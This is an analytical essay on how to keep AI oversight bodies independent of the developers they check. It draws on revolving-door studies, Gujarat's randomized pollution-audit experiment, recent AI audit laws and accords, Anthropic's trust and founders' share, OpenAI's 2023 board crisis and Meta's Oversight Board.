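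People also move from developers into oversight. In September 2026 the British government made Jade Leung vice-chair of its AI Security Institute (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She had worked at OpenAI before joining the institute, as had Beth Barnes before founding METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Such experience is useful to evaluators and need not make them lenient. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not.

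People can also lose a public post because of a past job. In April 2026, Collin Burns, who had worked for Anthropic, became director of the US testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He left within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says that the administration removed him after the White House realised where he had worked. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Researchers who want to lead a government institute may therefore avoid working for companies the government dislikes. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the administration didn't say why.

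### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period can restrict what a former official does in her new job or bar her from taking it. The SEC's one-year rule does the first. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes how it applied to Robert Khuzami, the former head of enforcement, when he joined Kirkland & Ellis. He couldn't personally appear before the SEC for the firm's clients, but he could advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. Former SEC staff also have to file a notice if they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. They filed 789 notices in five years, according to Chicago Booth, sometimes within days of their departure.

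Britain applied a similar restriction to Rishi Sunak, who had set up the country's AI Safety Institute as prime minister. When he became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, a government advisory committee told him not to lobby the British government for either company until July 2026, two years after he had left office. The restriction therefore covered only about the first nine months of his new roles.

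These rules make it harder for former officials to exploit their contacts, but they do little to prevent leniency in office, because officials can still take the job later as a reward. A safety board would need a rule that bars members from working for the company for a time after they leave. The rule should also cover consulting work and gifts of shares, or the company could pay a former member without employing her.

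Even an outright two-year ban on working for a developer removes only part of the reward. Suppose a job at a developer would pay a member 100 units a year more than her alternative. If she has 20 working years left, the ban cuts her total gain by 10 percent, from 2,000 units to 1,800. If she has four years left, it cuts the gain by half. The ban therefore does least to discourage young members, who have the most to gain from pleasing a future employer. It may remove more of the reward in AI, because knowledge of current models goes out of date quickly and the developer may no longer want to hire her after two years.

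Kempf favours barring analysts only from joining firms they have recently rated, because a broader ban would reduce their incentive to work hard. That rule suits a board overseeing one developer, since its members could still join a rival. But if a government panel judges every leading developer, the same rule would bar its members from most of the industry.

A board could also require members to disclose job talks with a company immediately and withdraw from decisions about it. This would help with the late deterioration that Kempf found, but not with a member who is lenient towards several companies before any of them has approached her, as the patent examiners seem to have been. After the financial crisis, American law required rating agencies to disclose when analysts moved to firms they had helped rate, and to review those analysts' earlier work. Independent experts could similarly review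 a former board member's decisions from her last year and publish their findings. A developer would then gain less from a member's favour, because the review might expose it.

### Promotions, pensions and members near retirement

A minister can still reward a loyal panel member with another public post if the cooling-off rule covers only jobs in industry. The panel's founding law could bar the minister who held power during a member's term from giving that member such a post. A later minister could still do so, but the member would find it much harder to guess what that minister would want. A permanent ban on public posts would waste more experience. Nearly half of all Supreme Court nominees between 1937 and 2016 were sitting appeals judges, so a ban on such promotions would have excluded many of the obvious candidates.

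A pension that starts when a member leaves would make her less afraid of unemployment, but it would have less effect on her hope of a much better job. The appeals judges in Black and Owens's study already had posts for life, and their votes still changed when a promotion became possible. A pension can also make a former member dependent on the company if the company pays it and can find a reason to stop.

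Paying members through a cooling-off period is a cheaper way to make a ban bearable. If each member of a five-person board with six-year terms received full pay for two years after leaving, the board would be paying about 1.7 former members at any time on average, which would add a third to its pay bill. The money should come from a fund that the overseen party can't cut off.

Appointing people near retirement should reduce the pull of later jobs, but someone with a distinguished career may still take another job. Cuéllar had already led a major research institution and served on a state's highest court when Anthropic hired him. It is also unclear whether younger people are more lenient. deHaan and colleagues checked whether younger SEC lawyers, who have more of their careers ahead of them, were easier on defendants, and age was not among the factors they linked to weaker enforcement.

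### The cost to a small pool of experts

Strict rules may discourage the people a board most needs from joining. An AI researcher who expects to return to industry might refuse a seat that would keep her out of it for two years. Those who accept could be wealthy, secure in a university post, or already hostile to developers, and a board made up only of such people might misjudge the technology. Tabakovic and Wollmann, despite their findings, warn that cooling-off periods could keep talented people out of the patent office. deHaan and colleagues expect that the SEC would have to pay more or struggle to recruit the best lawyers if it closed the revolving door.

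Neither study tested what happens when an agency introduces such a rule. Kempf's figures come closer, since they suggest that analysts work less accurately when their chance of a bank job falls. But she used changes in how many people banks were hiring and in whether an analyst's colleagues had left for a bank, not a ban. An employer might avoid much of the loss of accuracy if it raised pay or promoted people for good work when it introduced a ban.

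The objection is stronger for a testing institute than for a board. An institute needs a large technical staff and must regularly replace people who leave, so a two-year ban on joining any developer could make recruitment very difficult. A small board seldom needs a new member and can do without some candidates. For about two years after board members leave, it seems reasonable to keep them on full pay and ban them from joining developers they have judged. Most institute staff should probably only have to disclose job talks with a developer and stop working on its models.

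## Overseers hired and paid by the company they check

Even if an evaluator at an outside testing firm doesn't want a job with the developer whose models she tests, her firm probably hopes the developer will hire it again, which puts it in much the same position as a board member with a renewable term. The developer chooses its own overseer, reads each report before deciding on the next contract, and can usually switch firms without giving a reason.

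Limiting how long a testing firm may serve one client doesn't remove the pressure to go easy on clients. Unlike a board member on a single term, who has only one seat to lose, the firm always needs other clients. Suppose its only clients are five developers that each pay the same fee. After a harsh report, it might lose one client and 20 percent of its income, and if it became known for harshness, it might lose the other four. Even if it had to leave the first client soon anyway, it would still worry about losing the others.

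### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a system in which heavily polluting plants sent the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

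Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year test of a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for audits by private firms. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

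The old system worked badly. Plants that hired their own auditors and reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Towards the end of the second year, independent engineering colleges took their own readings at some of these plants. The auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit for particles in the air, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of their readings as just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 84 percent of the auditors' readings met the standard, compared with about 56 percent of the colleges'.

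The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- The colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

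Auditors working under these rules were 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some false reporting continued. Of the auditors' readings for airborne particles, 39 percent were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it. Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain this. The difference is strong evidence that people who file false reports for a client will report much more honestly when the client no longer controls their income.

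About six months after the last audit visit, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Several very dirty plants in the comparison group made the overall effect look larger, and capping their readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

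The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of its actions against plants with readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of its actions against plants with readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

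All the plants under the new rules got all four changes, so the experiment can't fully show how much each one contributed. Pay for accuracy began a year after the rest, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped then by about 0.26 standard deviations. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else might have changed too. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A central pool wouldn't stop plants from picking a lenient auditor if they could still choose, and auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work. A government that copied only one of the four changes shouldn't expect the full effect.

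### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. It should be much harder to withhold information from these evaluators than from a part-time board, which often knows only what executives tell it.

Access doesn't make evaluators independent, though. If a developer picks them and can end their contracts, they have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. They also need the right to publish without the developer's approval, or their findings may never become public. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's plan with bank supervision, which the company cites as a model, and argues that the plan lacks three things that make bank supervision work. A bank can't stop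 its supervisor's pay after a disagreement, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and its strongest measures include freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

Working inside the company could also make evaluators sympathetic to its staff. Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers every day. An outside body could move evaluators to another developer every few years, before friendships and shared habits become too strong. But after each move, some of what they had learned about the previous developer's systems would no longer be useful.

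### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the accord, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess its safety controls. Each company will also designate an independent committee of its board of directors to receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

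Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor, so each company apparently finds its own. The four commitments don't specify who pays the auditor, who can dismiss it or whether anyone outside the company may read its reports, and they don't define "independent". A company could hire a firm, keep a critical report private and choose a different firm the next year without breaking any of the commitments.

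The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the audited companies will help decide what counts as good practice. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings might raise antitrust concerns, since private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

If the board committee chose the auditor and set the fee, the auditor would have less need to please the executives who want to release a product. But if most of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office, like the co-opted directors whom Coles and colleagues studied, they might choose a lenient auditor unprompted. It would be safer if an outside body also had to approve any change of auditor, so that the company couldn't quietly drop a firm after a bad report.

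### State audit laws

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the threshold at more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The state's attorney general and its emergency management and homeland security agency enforce the law. The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

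The developer still selects the auditor and would normally pay its fee. The legal duty to have an audit strengthens the auditor a little, because a developer unhappy with a harsh report can't simply stop being audited. But the developer can look for a more lenient firm before each yearly audit. Few companies can meet the revenue threshold, so an auditor that loses one client may struggle to replace it.

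The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes a requirement that developers write, publish and follow their own framework for handling catastrophic risks. An honest auditor checking this requirement might have to pass a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework.

Crowell & Moring reports that California's new laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process for validating them. Validation can keep out incompetent firms, and the threat of losing it could discourage false reports, but it isn't enough if developers can choose freely among validated firms. Gujarat's auditors all had certificates they could lose, and many still filed false readings for the plants that hired them.

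American public companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their finances. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 didn't change this, though it gave a nonprofit corporation power to decide who may audit public companies, to investigate auditors and to fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had also wanted a rule making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt it.

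A state could move closer to the Gujarat model by paying a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests, rather than taking over every audit. An auditor who did three audits with ten repeatable tests in each would then face about six re-checks. If the auditor had falsified a third of the results, there would be about a 91 percent chance that the second team repeated at least one falsified test. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same access as the first auditor, who shouldn't know which tests will be repeated.

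### A shared fund and an independent body

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every participating developer contribute to a shared fund, which an independent body would use to pay a supervisory team inside each company, so that developers don't control their evaluators' pay. The team could halt any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they might gain if developers adopted the proposal.

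The body would have five to seven members on fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. Members would come from fields such as AI safety research, law and institutional investment, and no developer or investment fund that the body judges could have a seat. A levy on developers and large investors would fund the body, with no contributor providing more than 20 percent of the money.

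A developer that supplied a fifth of the budget could still threaten to withdraw it, but that threat is much weaker than a threat to cancel an evaluator's entire contract. The developer would also have less leverage than Meta has over its Oversight Board, which has a trust but depends on Meta alone for its money.

The proposal doesn't specify who would make the first appointments. The listed fields barely narrow the choice, since an institutional investor might own a large stake in an AI developer and a safety researcher might have just left a job at one. If the founding developers chose the first members, they could pick lenient people, and under the removal rule only their fellow members could remove them. A university or a court could make the first appointments, or a group of nominators could draw up a pool of candidates and select members from it by lot.

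The proposal also leaves open who would fill later vacancies and whether a member could serve a second three-year term. A single term of six or seven years would suit this body better.

The supervisory teams also lack full protection. The paper argues that a developer couldn't dismiss the person with the power to halt its work, because that person wouldn't report to its chief executive. But the developer could still end the contract that lets the whole team into the building. The paper recognises a similar danger when it describes a team that is independent in name, though the company chooses its members and can end its contract.

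The paper does not settle what happens when a developer stops contributing, but says a future contract should cover withdrawal. It accepts that such a contract would be weakest when it is most needed, because a company facing a halt to years of work might leave or move the work elsewhere. It suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with developers that have no supervisor. That could work on a company that needs money or computing power from others, but investors who expect a large profit from the halted model may not want to enforce the halt.

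The 20 percent cap also means that the body needs at least five contributors. If it has exactly five and one leaves, each of the others will be providing 25 percent, and the body would have to find a new contributor or break its own rule. The proposal requires two years of funding before the body publishes its first judgement, which would help at the start, but that money would run out unless someone kept adding to it.

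Developers could instead pay each year's contribution two years in advance. If a developer left after a critical judgement, the body would then have two years to replace the money before its budget was affected. A compulsory levy would be better still, because developers would have to keep paying even if they left the agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that lasting oversight will need a law. They point to the New York clearing house, whose member banks agreed to let it inspect them long before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house could suspend or expel a bank, and the task was later carried out under statute.

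Paying supervisors independently doesn't ensure that they will act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The supervisory teams should therefore have to record their decisions not to intervene, as the paper proposes, so that someone can examine those decisions later.

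### When few people can do the work

Random assignment requires several eligible auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI model properly, and some tests for biological or cyber dangers may require testers with a security clearance. A developer may also refuse to show its unreleased model to a firm that works for a rival. These exclusions could leave only one eligible firm.

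Even a short list is worth using. With three suitable firms, a developer has a one in three chance of getting its favourite, whereas under the usual arrangement it always does. The assigning body would have to decide which firms to exclude, because otherwise a developer could cite security to reject the two stricter ones. Confidentiality rules and separate teams within a testing firm might also address some worries about rivals.

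An AI evaluator may need months to learn how a developer builds and tests its models, so drawing a new evaluator every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work. A three-year assignment would give the evaluator time to use what it had learned, as long as the developer couldn't end it early or influence the next draw.

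It might also be possible for government staff with clearances to run the few tests that involve secret information, and for an assigned private firm to do the rest. That would enlarge the pool of firms eligible to do most of the audit, although the government staff would depend on whoever appoints them.

The number of evaluators can also grow. More firms wanted to join the Gujarat scheme than it could use, probably because it paid nearly twice the usual price and offered better working terms. A steady income from a central fund could persuade universities and cybersecurity firms to train AI evaluators. This would take years, and developers would compete for the same people by offering higher salaries.

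Scarcity may not be enough to protect evaluators without reform, even though a developer that must have an audit can't easily replace one of only three firms, and a firm with few rivals has more reason to guard its reputation. Duflo and colleagues note that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight. Arthur Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world when it approved the accounts of Enron, a client that paid it millions.

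If only one evaluator is qualified, the other three changes from Gujarat can still be used. A central fund could pay the evaluator under a long contract that the developer can't end, and a government institute could re-check some of its tests. Pay for accuracy needs more caution. Two teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, but an AI evaluator might find a danger that the re-checkers missed, and a bonus based on agreement would penalise the evaluator for finding it. The bonus should therefore cover only tests that another team can repeat exactly.

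## Oversight boards set up by AI developers

When a developer sets up its own oversight board, it writes the rules on appointment, renewal, removal and pay. Anthropic gave a group of trustees the power to elect most of its directors. OpenAI put a nonprofit foundation in charge of its business. Meta created a board of outsiders that can overturn its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

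### Anthropic's trustees

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale at $83 a share, and that trading began on November 19, 2026. The new shareholders have little control. The co-founders hold one special share through a company of their own, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another, which lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors.

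The trustees choose directors, who oversee and can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees don't test AI models or approve releases, so one who wanted to avoid trouble with the company would never have to suppress a finding. She could vote for directors who were unlikely to cause trouble.

Anthropic said in 2023 that its own board had picked the trust's first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic's executives have no vote on whether a trustee stays, so the trust avoids the arrangement that seems to have influenced Strasbourg judges before 2010.

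A trustee who wants to stay needs her colleagues to re-elect her every year. Over six years she would face five votes, while a member with a single six-year term would face none. If most of the trustees were close to the company, they could replace a colleague who wasn't by waiting a few months for her term to end and electing someone else.

Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which matters more now that the shares trade publicly. The first trade was at $111.50, so a trustee who had held $1 million of shares at the offer price would have gained about $343,000 that day and might have hesitated to elect a director who wanted to delay a product. The 2023 announcement applies the rule against owning shares only to trustees, not to the directors they elect, although it acknowledges that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with stockholders. It doesn't mention whether trustees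 receive a fee or who would pay it.

In July 2026 Anthropic added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to the trust, and in August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left for his executive job at the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs filled one of two open seats in October. That left four trustees and one vacancy. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, was the only one of the original five trustees who remained.

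The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In October 2026 the trust consisted of Shah, Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank. All four have run large organisations or research projects, but none made a career in AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Trustees without technical training may be willing to confront the company, but they will find it harder to judge when to do so.

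The trust has also been slow to fill its own seats, and because it chooses its own members, no higher body can press it to act faster. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, but the next new trustee, Fontaine, did not join until June 2025.

### Who elects the seven directors

Press accounts of the trust's power differ. In October 2026 Kahn described a right to elect a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, puts the number at four of seven board members and adds that the trust can stop company decisions.

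Anthropic's registration statement, or S-1, is the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the S-1 lets Anthropic's trust elect and remove a majority of the board, which is four of its seven authorised seats. The S-1 gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, the trust would have to elect directors willing to do so and replace any who refused.

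A majority of authorised seats is not always a majority of the people in the room. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held each seat in early October, before the listing. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had three directors in place: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. (The company never said who had appointed Liddell, so loops inferred it by elimination.)

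The trust's fourth board seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. This left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie. For more than four months, the trust lacked the board majority it had a right to.

One of the four seats may also be harder to fill than the others. According to thezvi's reading of the S-1, the trust's directors will form a majority, except that one of their seats is "trickier". If the trust can fill that seat only with the founders' consent, and they refuse, the board would again be split three to three.

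This would weaken the trust most in ordinary decisions. Executives can normally release a new model unless the board stops them, so the trust's three directors would need a fourth vote to delay it, which they wouldn't have. If the chief executive could still break ties, he could decide the matter himself. But the old charter didn't let him break a tie when he had a conflict of interest, so a motion to dismiss him would fail at three to three if he voted and pass by three to two if he had to abstain.

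The founders would lose nothing by refusing consent, because the empty seat would already give them what they wanted. The trust could therefore fill the seat, which carries the deciding vote, only with someone the founders approved. Requiring the other directors' consent instead would have much the same result, since the founders' votes now elect them. A charter could reduce the problem by letting the trust's candidate serve temporarily if the parties had not agreed on a director within, say, 60 days.

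### The founders' share

Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares seven drafts of Anthropic's S-1, found that the first had no special share for the founders and a later one added one. The share carries a fixed 50.1 percent of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, however many ordinary shares the company issues. It gives the founders no additional claim on profits.

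Seven co-founders decide how to cast this vote, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them are enough. If they can't agree, the share's votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. The founders' vote decides who holds three of the seats, but not the trust's other four.

The founders' control has no fixed end date and lapses only after most of them have left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that an outsider who bought a large stake couldn't replace the whole board at once.

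The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement, and that the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew. In October 2026 loops found no such override in the company's charter, which allowed the trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. The override is therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which the company had not published. Thezvi concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain matters through shares that depend almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity.

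If outside investors could override the trust, trustees would have reason to worry about profits. Amazon and Google each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but they receive shares without general voting rights, which reduces that danger. If founders and employees can override the trust, however, the power belongs to the people whose work the trust is supposed to check. Even if they never use it, a trustee would still have to consider, before backing a confrontational director, whether the staff would side with her or with their chief executive.

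### Anthropic's case and its critics

Anthropic argues that directors of an ordinary American company answer only to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them. Members of the public harmed by a product can do none of these things, and Anthropic expects AI to have unusually large effects on people who never signed a contract with it. The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public's interests against stockholders' profits but gives them no reason to do so. In its view, the trust gives them a reason, because people with no financial interest in the company choose four of the directors.

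The company also defends the override. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend the design to others. A structure that nobody can change is dangerous if the first version turns out to be wrong. This argument is reasonable, but it supports an override that requires broad agreement among people with different interests, and founders and employees of the same company largely share the same interests.

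On the founders' share, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the S-1 as calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The filing also warns investors that the company's choices may reduce the value of their shares. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure AI systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports his pledge not to "bend to either business or political pressure".

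The founders' share and the trust both help if investors demand a hasty release and the founders want to wait. But if the founders themselves want the hasty release, their share makes things worse, and only the trust could stop them. Anthropic's case for the share therefore depends on the founders continuing to want the right thing, and an oversight board exists partly because people can't be sure they will.

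The founders will face strong commercial pressure, whatever their intentions. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to The Tech Portal. It owes $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A long delay to a new model could make those bills hard to pay. The founders also have a personal financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Dario Amodei's holding at about 245 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price. However, the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity.

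Some investors object that the arrangement gives public shareholders too little say, while people worried about AI safety object that the trust may be too weak and that outsiders can't check whether it is. loops wanted Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to elect directors in certain ways. The safety complaint bears more directly on independence, because a trustee's protection is hard to judge when the document that creates it is private.

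Because so few people control the election of directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Her seat doesn't let her elect the trust's directors, but she could suggest candidates.

So far the trust has shown that it can appoint directors. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports one appointment and includes praise for Hastings from both the trust's chair and the company's president. One would expect such agreement whether the trust chose well or chose people the company liked. There is no publicly known case yet in which the trustees and the founders wanted different directors.

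### How OpenAI's directors lost their seats

Until 2025 the directors of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. They chose their own successors, and no investor had the legal power to remove them. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

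Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Many probably believed the board had made a terrible mistake. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion and might have collapsed if Altman stayed away. On November 21, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement for his return. Of the four board members who had acted against Altman, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever gave up their seats, and Adam D'Angelo stayed on. Sutskever had by then said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

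These directors had more formal protection than most of the board members in the earlier sections. They needed nobody's approval for another term, and only their fellow directors could remove them. But their opponents didn't need the power to remove them. Even if the directors won, their opponents could take away the staff, and with them most of what the nonprofit controlled.

People still disagree about whether the directors dismissed Altman over safety. Fortune says safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, the firm reported that the directors had acted within their authority, but that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the report. The new directors had an interest in a finding that let Altman stay, although that doesn't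 make the finding wrong. Toner later said Altman had withheld information from the board, and that she and her colleagues learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

Critics think the structure of these boards was a mistake. Fortune quotes the legal scholar Jesse Fried on an earlier example, the independent board that the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept after Unilever bought it. Fried argues that the board's members could do great damage to Unilever and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. After a dispute over one of the brand's decisions, seven American states together sold almost $1 billion of holdings in Unilever. Fried called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed that nobody would copy it.

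Fried's argument is partly right about OpenAI's old board, which gave the public little explanation for a decision that affected hundreds of people's jobs. To survive a fight like this, a board needs to explain itself quickly and have some support among the staff. But Fried is concerned with the owner of the business. A safety board that blocks a dangerous product will unavoidably cause the owner some loss, and letting the owner remove the board for that would defeat the purpose of having one.

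If directors appointed by Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei, employees might threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did when its board dismissed Sam Altman. They might also be able to join the founders in overruling the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had no legal means to overrule their board.

### OpenAI's present boards

The agreement that brought Altman back also created a new board, with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers as members. The board was therefore partly the result of bargaining with Altman, whom it would oversee. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

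In May 2024 the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise on major decisions. Altman was a member until that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a model's release until the company dealt with safety concerns.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation in which the foundation held about 26 percent. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made several undertakings:

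- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the company's mission and not its shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he may observe the company's meetings.
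- Within a year, at least two foundation directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company has to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These undertakings address some of the problems of 2023. A committee that can halt a release can be effective without dismissing the chief executive, so staff are less likely to see its decision as an attack on the company. A state official can also act if OpenAI breaks the undertakings. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable arrangement.

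Appointments remain the weak point. The foundation's board chooses its own members and decides who sits on the safety committee. When the reorganisation took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director who approved a risky launch for the company might then have to judge her own decision if the foundation were asked to halt it. The one-year deadline helps only a little, because on a foundation board of eight, two directors who serve only there would still leave six who serve on both boards.

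Kolter needs the support of these colleagues, including Altman, to remain chair. They may have already approved a release that he is deciding whether to stop, though this does not show that he would hesitate to stop it.

The foundation's stake in the company creates a further difficulty. It was worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation, and the foundation plans to give large sums to medical research and other causes. If halting a model cut the company's value by 10 percent, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have given away. The directors are supposed to ignore this when deciding safety questions, but they may find that difficult because they could tell themselves that the money would save lives.

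### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board deals with a narrower subject than AI safety, but it is a useful comparison because Meta published detailed rules for choosing and protecting its members. The board decides whether Facebook and Instagram were right to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta has promised to obey those rulings. It also makes broader recommendations, which Meta can reject.

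Facebook (now Meta) chose the four co-chairs of its Oversight Board. The co-chairs and the company together picked the other 16 founding members, whom they announced in May 2020. Since then, a committee of sitting members has chosen candidates, though Meta and the public may suggest names. The trustees of a separate trust that funds the board formally appoint the members, who can serve up to three three-year terms.

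The trustees can remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct but not for how she decided a case. Few AI developers or technology companies have a rule that explicitly forbids punishing a member for her findings. As with any removal for cause, someone could still use misconduct as a pretext, but they would have to persuade trustees who don't run Meta's business.

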